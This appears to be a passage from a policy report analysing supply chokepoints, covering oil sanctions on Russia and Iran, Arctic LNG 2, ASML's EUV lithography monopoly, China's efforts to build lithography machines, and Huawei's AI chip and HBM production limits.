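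The closure shows that a product with many producers can still depend on a narrow route. Exporters with enough time and money can build around such a route. Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that companies and governments are building or considering bypass pipelines with another 7 million barrels a day of capacity, at a cost of about $40 billion. The blockade is also indiscriminate, because a shortage of a widely traded fuel raises prices for every importer.

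### Sanctions on Russia and Iran

Sanctions on oil exports usually leave the oil available but remove some of its buyers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union stopped importing most seaborne Russian crude. The G7 countries and the EU also barred their shipping and insurance companies from handling Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. They designed this price cap to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market. The United States had already reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil in 2018, threatening to penalise foreign buyers, and sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company in 2019.

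A country's oil production minus its consumption is a rough measure of how much it can export. The table shows this difference in millions of barrels a day, using Energy Institute figures that include liquids separated from natural gas but don't account for changes in stocks.

| Country | Before the sanctions | Lowest year since | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7.5 (2021) | 7.1 (2025) | 7.1 |
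| Iran | 3.2 (2017) | 1.5 (2020) | 3.2 |
| Venezuela | 1.2 (2018) | 0.4 (2021) | 0.8 |

Russia's surplus fell by only about 5 percent in four years. Sanctions may explain only part of that fall, because Russia also cut production under an agreement with OPEC, and Ukraine attacked its refineries and ports. American sanctions hurt Iran much more at first. Its surplus had nearly halved by 2019, before the pandemic reduced demand everywhere. By 2025 it was back to its 2017 level, although the sanctions remained in force.

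Sanctions had a clearer effect on the price. In January 2023, Russia's main export crude, Urals, sold for more than $30 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark. In 2024 the average gap was less than half as wide. A $10-a-barrel discount on all of Russia's 2025 surplus would cost the country about $26 billion a year. A discount acts somewhat like a production tax, and work by Ahlvik and colleagues suggests that such a tax reduces exploration long before it reduces output from existing wells. Some of the damage to Russian production may therefore not appear for years.

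Most of the discounted oil goes to Asia. India imports 86 percent of the oil it consumes and China 73 percent, so both gain from a cheaper supplier. India bought very little Russian crude before 2022 but soon afterward became one of its largest buyers. Small independent refineries in China buy most of Iran's exports.

Russia and Iran reach those buyers with what officials call a shadow fleet, mostly tankers that shell companies buy near the end of their normal working lives. The companies register the ships in countries that make few checks and insure them outside the G7 or not at all. Crews turn off their tracking systems and may transfer oil to another ship at sea, so the cargo arrives with papers showing a different origin. By the end of 2025 the EU had put nearly 600 vessels on its sanctions list. Used tankers, like second-hand cigarette machines, are hard to keep from a determined buyer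 because many people sell them and few features tie them to one use.

Russian piped gas has been much harder to redirect than oil. A tanker turned away from Rotterdam can sail to India, but gas from a field connected only to Europe needs a new pipeline or a liquefaction plant before it can reach another buyer. Before 2022, Russia supplied up to 49 percent of Europe's imported gas, mostly through pipelines. By 2025, Russian pipelines supplied 13.6 percent. Europe still imported 20.3 billion cubic metres of Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2025, and plans to stop buying it by autumn 2027.

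Physical attacks have recently constrained Russian and Iranian exports in ways that sanctions did not. The IEA attributes part of 2026's diesel shortage to persistent attacks on Russian energy infrastructure. It also lowered its forecast of 2027 world supply because of constrained Iranian shipments, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026).

### Equipment that few companies supply

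Some inputs to oil and gas production also come mainly from a few companies. Three US-based companies, SLB, Halliburton and Baker Hughes, lead the international market for oilfield services such as drilling, well measurement and hydraulic fracturing. Halliburton and Baker Hughes sold their Russian businesses to local managers in 2022, and in early 2025 the US government banned petroleum services to Russia altogether. Yet Russian crude output in 2025 was only 3 percent lower than in 2021. Much of the equipment and most of the workers stayed in Russia, and conventional Russian fields do not need the most advanced methods.

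Foreign companies matter more when a project is new and technically difficult. In 2014, ExxonMobil and the Russian company Rosneft found oil under the Kara Sea in the Arctic. American sanctions that year forced ExxonMobil to stop, and Rosneft did not bring the field into production over the following decade.

LNG plants offer a better comparison with chips. They cool natural gas to about −162°C, turning it into a liquid with about one six-hundredth of the volume. Only a few companies make heat exchangers, compressors and turbines large enough for this. Arctic projects also need icebreaking tankers. South Korean shipyards built the first fleet of Arc7 tankers, the strongest class in regular commercial use, which can travel through ice about two metres thick.

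Arctic LNG 2, on Russia's Gydan Peninsula, needed all of this equipment. Its main owner, the Russian company Novatek, planned three production lines, each able to make 6.6 million tonnes of LNG a year, and 21 Arc7 tankers. The EU banned exports of liquefaction equipment to Russia in April 2022, and Western suppliers withdrew. By then Novatek already had much of the equipment for the first line. It turned to Chinese turbines to continue the project, completed the second line late and postponed the third.

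The United States sanctioned Novatek's Arctic LNG 2 project in November 2023. The project's first production line started up in December, but Novatek had no ice-class tankers for it and foreign customers did not take its gas. Ordinary tankers loaded several cargoes from August 2024, once the ice had retreated for the summer, but Novatek could not find buyers and stopped production that October.

Arctic LNG 2 delivered its first cargo in late August 2025 to a terminal at Beihai in southern China, which then received more. This was about twenty months after production began. By the end of 2025 the project was exporting regularly, but far below the 13.2 million tonnes a year that its two completed liquefaction trains could produce. The first Arc7 ice-class tanker completed for the project at a Russian shipyard did not arrive until around the end of the year.

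The restrictions on equipment, shipping and sales overlapped, so this history does not show the effect of denying equipment alone. The first train had most of its machinery but stood idle because it lacked ships and customers. It resumed exports when a Chinese buyer accepted the cargoes, before any supplier had lifted its ban. The lack of equipment did more to hold back the later trains and winter deliveries.

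### Denying equipment and denying a market

A ban on buying oil leaves the wells and their crews in place. The producer then needs only one large customer willing to ignore the ban, whom it can attract with a discount. Tightening the ban tends to widen the discount, which makes evasion more profitable. A ban on selling equipment can stop production before it starts, whatever the buyer offers. But it does little to facilities that are already equipped, and it gives the target a reason to develop its own supplier or find one in a third country.

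Refusing to sell AI chips is more like refusing to sell liquefaction equipment than refusing to buy Russian crude. A ban on either export leaves the buyer with whatever arrived before it took effect. Control over equipment matters more for AI than for gas, because Novatek had to ship its gas through ice and find a port that would accept it, whereas an AI developer can serve customers over a network. Supplier states would therefore have fewer chances to stop a displaced laboratory once it had enough chips.

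## EUV lithography: one supplier and China's attempt to replace it

Refusing to sell AI chips stops only buyers who cannot make their own. The makers of the most advanced chips need EUV machines from ASML, which has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. How long this chokepoint holds against China depends on how soon the engineers can turn the prototype into a machine that a chip factory can run continuously.

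### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects an image onto a wafer, somewhat like a slide projector. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it and so records the image. Light with a shorter wavelength can form a finer image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), compared with 193 nanometres in the best DUV machines.

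No ordinary lamp produces enough EUV light for a factory, so ASML's machines make it from tin:

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A much stronger pulse turns it into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second.
3. A curved mirror collects the light and focuses it into the scanner.
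4. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, a patterned mirror that carries the design for one layer of the chip.
5. Another set of mirrors shrinks the reflected image and projects it onto the wafer.
6. A moving stage carries the wafer in step with the mask during each exposure and then shifts it to the next position.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that reaches it. After eleven reflections, only about 2 percent is left (0.7¹¹), so the source has to be very powerful. The mirrors have to be smooth to within the width of an atom, and Zeiss, the German company that makes them, needs months to produce one.

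The stage has to be fast and precise. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, its NXE:3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. At one wafer every 16 seconds and about a hundred exposures per wafer, the stage has less than a sixth of a second for each exposure. It must also line up every layer with the one below to within about a nanometre.

### Why nobody else sells one

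An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Some of them are as hard to replace as ASML. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company that supplied its light sources. ASML's contracts bar core suppliers from providing EUV components to anyone else. A competitor would therefore have to reproduce several specialised companies as well as ASML.

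EUV lithography took more than twenty years to develop. An industry consortium began commercial work on it in 1997, and ASML joined in 1999. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and began shipping a high-volume model in 2017. Chipmakers first used its machines for commercial production in 2019. Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in ASML while EUV was still earning nothing. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never produced a commercial EUV machine.

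Each EUV machine costs between $200 million and $300 million, according to The Korea Herald. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, and earned €11.6 billion from them, or roughly €240 million apiece. ASML (2026) expected to be able to make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to increase that capacity by 30 percent for 2027. The main customers are TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix. Samsung recently ordered about 20 machines for one factory, equal to nearly a third of ASML's 2026 capacity.

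EUV machines are much easier to control than any input to tobacco or oil. Each one weighs about 180 tonnes, and only a handful of companies buy them, so a small laboratory could not acquire one unnoticed. ASML also has little commercial reason to risk a doubtful sale, because its customers are ordering machines faster than it can expand. Makers of cigarette filter tow, by contrast, had spare capacity and a shrinking market.

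### Making advanced chips without EUV

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows roughly from a simple formula:

F = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process, and engineers struggle to push it much below 0.3. The best DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print details as small as about 43 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machines, with an NA of 0.33, can print details of about 12 nanometres, and its newest, with an NA of 0.55, can print details of about 7.

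Chipmakers call their manufacturing generations "7 nm" or "5 nm", but the names no longer give the size of any part of the chip. An immersion machine can make 28 nm chips with one exposure per layer. To make more advanced chips with it, a factory has to use multipatterning, which builds up a single layer in several steps. In one version, the factory prints a row of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls of film for each line, doubling the number of lines. Doing this twice turns 43-nanometre lines into 11-nanometre ones, slightly finer than a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure. The method produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

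TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018. Some Chinese companies hope to go further. SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, obtained a patent in late 2023 for using repeated DUV patterning to make 5 nm-class chips, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research company.

The extra exposures slow a factory down. ASML's fastest immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If a layer needs four exposures, one machine can finish that layer on about 82 wafers an hour, and a factory would need almost three machines to keep up with one EUV machine. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts the price of an immersion machine at nearly $90 million, so three would cost about as much as one EUV machine. Much of the added expense must therefore come from the coating,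 etching and cleaning between exposures, and from chips ruined by errors.

Each extra exposure reduces the share of chips that work. Suppose 98 percent of chips survive each exposure. If ten layers need one exposure each, 82 percent of the chips will work. If each layer needs four, only 45 percent will. TrendForce cites second-hand figures suggesting that 5 nm-class wafers from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cost up to 50 percent more and yield as few as 33 percent working chips. If a competitor's wafers yield 80 percent, each working chip from SMIC would cost up to about 3.6 times as much. A phone maker could hardly afford that, but a government that cannot buy AI chips elsewhere may pay it.

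Multipatterning lets chipmakers do without EUV machines, but China still relies on ASML for the DUV machines it uses instead. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies bought from ASML before restrictions took effect. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and Dutch rules still allow it to buy some immersion models. To expand its most advanced production without Dutch permission, China needs to make its own immersion machines.

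### China's DUV machines

China has begun mass-producing immersion machines, according to an unnamed source cited in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a July 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that took in teams from two Chinese lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The 2027 target is about 15 percent of the 131 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2025.

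Five machines is a small number to call "mass production." The first are going to SMIC and two other chipmakers for testing, and Aishengna has published no figures for their speed or alignment. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that building a handful of machines is different from building machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

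According to Tom's Hardware, the new machines also depend on Japan for many critical components, and late deliveries have limited output in 2026. The Japanese government could therefore still obstruct production by restricting exports of those parts. The plan for 20 machines assumes domestic suppliers that China does not yet have.

SMEE's record is another reason for caution. It has worked on DUV lithography since 2002 and earned about $50 million from an early model before discontinuing it for lack of interest. In 2023 one of its shareholders announced a 28 nm machine and promptly deleted the claim. TechInsights, a semiconductor research company, estimated that this machine would have to sell for a small fraction of the price of ASML's equivalent to compete on running costs. That year a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics had verified domestic lithography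 machines but no chipmaker had dared to run one in its factory.

### China's EUV prototypes

Reuters based its account of the Shenzhen machine mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said that a team including former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, although people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Chinese authorities and Huawei, which helps coordinate the project, did not respond to Reuters.

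Optics are the main weakness, because the project has struggled to obtain anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. The team built the machine partly from parts salvaged from older ASML equipment and bought second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used parts from Nikon and Canon. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components to learn how they work. Engineers can learn how to build a machine by studying salvaged parts, but China cannot produce it in quantity until Chinese suppliers can make those parts.

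Chinese laboratories are also behind on light sources. According to Tom's Hardware, a source developed by Lin Nan, who once led ASML's light source work, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with roughly 5.5 percent for a commercially viable source. It would therefore need a laser 1.6 times as powerful to produce as much light. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light with a different method, while ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600.

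In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that it was still three to five years from mass production. The company specifies an output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

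If speed fell in proportion to power, an ASML machine with a 15-watt light source instead of a 600-watt one would process about six wafers an hour. ASML's sources produced about 10 watts in 2007 and 125 to 150 watts in its early high-volume machines a decade later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (2026). These comparisons are approximate because companies can measure power at different points along the light's path. The start-up also has no complete lithography machine to use its source in.

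South Korean specialists doubted that the announcement meant much for chip production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, who suspected that China was trying to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions were pointless. Ahn added that a Korean company making EUV sources for inspection equipment could truthfully claim a similar achievement. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects were under pressure to show results and attract more money.

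### When China might succeed

The most detailed public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), written jointly for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the website The Substrate. It predicts when China will have machines in large-scale commercial use that can make 7 nm chips with immersion DUV, and 5 nm chips or better with EUV.

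The AI Futures Project forecast estimates each date in two ways. The first takes the time the global industry needed to go from early development to commercial production and adds it to the year China began. The second matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed from there. The table shows the calculations, using details from the full forecast.

| Machine and method | China's starting point | Years added | Result |
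|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry history | SMEE's founding in 2002, or its first tool of an early DUV type in 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV, matching machines | Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, industry history | A national plan in 2015, or Huawei's larger role from 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, matching machines | The Shenzhen prototype in 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

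The 23 years run from the EUV consortium of 1997 to TSMC's first commercial 5 nm chips in 2020. The other EUV estimate rests on Low and colleagues' judgment that the Shenzhen prototype resembles demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. They conclude that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then move earlier or later based on other evidence.

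The dates in the four rows are less independent than they look, because they are all based on the history of one technology and, for the most part, one company. They also assume that China will need as long as the pioneers did. If China made the same progress as ASML in half the time, the matching method would give a date of 2031 or 2032 for commercial EUV.

China has several advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that tin works, so it can skip ASML's experiments with xenon. It can also learn from decades of published research, former ASML staff and stolen trade secrets. A state fund with $48 billion to invest has targeted lithography. ASML's suppliers risked money on a technology that might never sell, whereas Chinese suppliers know that it works and that their government wants it. AI systems may also speed up the software, simulation and design work, although engineers would still have to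 run physical experiments.

Other differences between ASML's development of EUV and China's effort could delay China further. ASML drew on companies that already led the world in optics and lasers, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist that China uses with two older kinds of DUV machine, and they have barely begun research on resist for EUV. ASML also refined its machines inside TSMC's factories, where engineers could tell a fault in the lithography from a fault elsewhere in the process. Chinese chipmakers have less experience with that work, and export controls limit their access to other advanced tools.

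The 2030 target for Shenzhen is consistent with a forecast of the late 2030s. People close to the project expect a prototype to produce working chips by 2030, and ASML took ten years to go from its first full prototype in 2010 to commercial 5 nm production. The DUV news of July 2026 does not change the forecast either, because Low and colleagues had already allowed for Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production from 2027. They expected such a machine to make 28 nm chips well but to need years of improvement before it could make 7 nm chips in volume.

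Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. According to TrendForce, they think China could produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The forecasts may differ partly because they count different things, since a factory can use immersion machines in volume without making 7 nm chips on them. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for thirteen years before anyone used them commercially.

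A government that ignored cost may be able to use a poor EUV machine to supply one large cluster for training frontier AI years before it could sell competitive chips. Suppose a wafer yields 20 working AI processors and needs 14 EUV exposures. A cluster of 100,000 processors would then take 5,000 wafers and 70,000 exposures. A machine that managed only six exposures an hour could complete them in about sixteen months if it never stopped. No Chinese EUV machine has come close to that reliability, and the factory would also need every other tool and material.

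### Whether the controls created the competition

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. The policy journal American Affairs published the claim that the chokepoint strategy "has now been shown to have failed" because Chinese officials and companies responded so effectively. SMEE's early history supports part of this argument, because chipmakers that could buy from ASML had little reason to accept a worse machine and help improve it.

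Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. The memory maker YMTC, which bought about half its equipment from American companies before the United States restricted it in 2022, now builds factories mostly with Chinese tools.

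Lithography has benefited least. Chinese suppliers hold only 18 percent of the domestic lithography market, mostly in equipment for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40 percent of the market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Guaranteed customers can fund years of improvement, but they don't give Chinese toolmakers access to Zeiss's mirrors.

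China was also trying to replace foreign lithography long before the controls. The government backed SMEE's DUV work in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, and the campaign that led to the Shenzhen prototype began around 2019. The controls probably made that campaign more urgent and better funded. Without them, however, Chinese chipmakers could have been using ASML's EUV machines since about 2019, more than a decade before the earliest date in the AI Futures Project forecast for Chinese-made machines.

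Supporters of export controls did not expect them to work forever. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an early brief from a Georgetown University research centre, called lithography the main chokepoint in China's AI chip supply. It predicted that coordinated controls could keep China dependent on imported chips in the near to medium term, and that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. TrendForce (2026) expects that China will eventually mass-produce lithography machines, given time and capital. Critics are right that refusing to sell to China gives it a reason to build its own machines, but China has worked on EUV for years and still has no EUV machine that makes chips.

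### Spare parts and servicing

ASML keeps some influence over its machines after it sells them. In an EUV machine, tin gradually contaminates the mirror that collects the light, and the equipment that makes the tin droplets wears out. DUV machines need replacement laser parts and regular adjustment to keep successive layers aligned. Much of the necessary software, diagnostic knowledge and spare parts comes from ASML or its suppliers. If they stopped helping, a factory might keep its machines running, but it would probably produce fewer good chips as faults accumulated.

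Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025 (ASML, 2026). Revenue from them grew by 26.2 percent that year, mainly because customers owned more machines, used some more heavily and bought more upgrades. The figures show how much business installed machines create, but they are worldwide and include optional improvements, so they do not show how quickly a Chinese factory would fail without help.

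Withdrawing service would affect the DUV machines that China bought before the controls and now uses to make all of its advanced chips. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would ban servicing of immersion machines at five leading Chinese companies. Chinese factories are already preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. The first Aishengna machines are also a possible replacement, though a poor one.

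Withholding servicing could be more effective against a country that relies on EUV machines. Nobody outside ASML's network can yet supply a full set of parts for them, and China has only a prototype EUV machine. If the government of a chipmaking country such as Taiwan or South Korea decided to host an AI laboratory that other supplier states wanted to stop, the Netherlands could threaten the output of factories already running by withholding servicing. Carrying out the threat would hurt an ally and everyone who buys its chips, and it would not stop the AI chips already in data centres.

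## Huawei's AI chips: fabrication and memory without foreign suppliers

China can already make AI chips without EUV machines. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. American rules bar TSMC from making these chips and bar the three big memory companies from supplying their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's output therefore shows roughly what a large state can build without foreign fabrication or HBM. In 2026, that output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, but more than twice the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

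### Processors and memory come from different factories

The processor in an Ascend chip consists of one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. In China, SMIC makes them. The memory comes from a different kind of factory, one that makes DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. China's largest DRAM maker is CXMT. A die without memory is useless, so the scarcer part limits output:

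chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. With 2 million dies and 4 million stacks, Huawei could assemble 500,000 chips, with a million dies left over.

HBM is much harder to make than ordinary DRAM because the manufacturer has to thin the memory dies, run vertical connections through them, and stack and bond eight or more, and layers can crack or warp. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that about 35 percent of the dies CXMT makes for HBM3, an older generation, are usable and that 70 percent of its output survives stacking. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25 percent.

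### TSMC dies and Samsung memory

Huawei built up its AI chip business largely with foreign parts. TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, although its customer on paper was a Chinese company called Sophgo. Engineers who took the chips apart found that the dies matched Huawei's. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, notified the authorities and maintained that it had followed the rules, but still faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at over 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs if every die worked. Although TSMC dominates its market, it did not refuse these orders because it did not know that Huawei was the buyer.

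Chinese companies bought most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before a US ban took effect. The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of a total of 11.4 million. Other suppliers and routes brought the stockpile to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. Buyers had months of warning because the press had discussed the planned controls.

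Samsung was then in much the same position as the makers of cigarette filter tow. It had memory to sell but had failed to get it into Western AI chips. By 2026 there was a worldwide memory shortage, which Wang and colleagues expect to make HBM suppliers less willing to risk breaking the rules. Some HBM still reaches China. Companies in third countries ship it inside partly assembled modules, which the rules do not treat as finished processors. Chinese companies then remove the memory and mount it on domestic chips.

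### SMIC's dies and CXMT's memory

SMIC's yields are also low for its 7 nm chips. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. An Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, while TSMC needs about three months for similar work.

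SMIC can nevertheless make more dies than Huawei has memory for. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B. Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips that year, some of them with TSMC dies. For 2026, they calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, but at most 300,000, less than a sixteenth as many, with only Chinese HBM.

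At the end of 2025, CXMT was processing about 265,000 wafers a month and using only about 5,000 of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to use 30,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Low yields are one reason for the slow start. CXMT also earns more from ordinary DRAM, which gives more than three times as much memory per wafer and has become very profitable in the shortage. The prospectus for its 2026 share listing does not mention HBM. The Chinese government could press CXMT to convert more of its production, and Wang and colleagues already assume some pressure in their forecast, but a government order would not improve CXMT's yields.

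In November 2026, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent samples of the newer HBM3E to several chip designers, but its yields were 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and the samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT was also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai worth at least $2.5 billion. A smaller company, XMC, had been building an HBM line since early 2024 but had no confirmed output.

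### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated Huawei's 2026 AI chip production by adding up the memory from each source and assigning it to the chips that could use it. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory. Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million units.

The table converts each row into H100e. An Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about 0.51 times the speed of an H100. The 910C does not support 8-bit arithmetic directly, so its figure of 0.76 is its 16-bit speed relative to an H100's.

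| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably CXMT, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each is roughly a seventh as fast, so their total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6 percent.

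For the 910C row, for example, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, and that this share held about 166 million gigabytes. It subtracts the memory that Huawei had used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for the one chip in five that fails in packaging. That leaves enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Because Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, the stockpile had enough left for another 150,000.

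The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also doubtful, since it depends on CXMT and XMC producing in volume. But Epoch AI made cautious assumptions about timing. It treated each forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers as a rate reached only at the end of the year and allowed five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Without those assumptions, the estimate for Chinese HBM would be four times as high, and Huawei's total would be a little over 5 percent of Nvidia's.

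Patel and colleagues forecast enough Chinese HBM for at most 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Huawei can make many more chips than that, mainly because half of them use other memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. It moves data half as fast as the 910C's memory, and a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei, however, calls it a low-cost HBM.

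The 950PR is designed for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slower memory holds it back less than it does training or generating the answer. Huawei has therefore found a partial substitute for HBM, but one more useful for running models than for developing them.

### Why the bottleneck moves by 2028

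Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone once the stockpile is gone. In 2026 that would be only about half a percent of Nvidia's compute output. By 2028 Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year, but Nvidia might make nearly 100 million, so the share would be about 1 percent. The size of the gap depends on how much usable memory each company has and how much computing speed it pairs with each gigabyte:

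output gap = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte

This is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. The first factor falls because CXMT is expanding. The second rises because Nvidia's chips are gaining speed faster than memory, while Huawei plans to add memory faster than speed. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will be twice as fast as the 950DT but will have 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. The same supply of HBM would therefore give Huawei a third less compute in 960s than in that version.

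Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Even then, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's, because each gigabyte would still be paired with a much slower processor than Nvidia's.

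The factor of 9 depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia used more, it could make fewer chips from the same memory supply, and Huawei's share would be larger. Huawei also does better when the comparison uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. It would produce 1.4 percent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

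Huawei's processors are slower than Nvidia's mainly because SMIC cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC can. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. SMIC's next process should raise density by 20 percent, but TSMC will also have a denser process by then. Huawei still plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. Most of that gain would have to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package.

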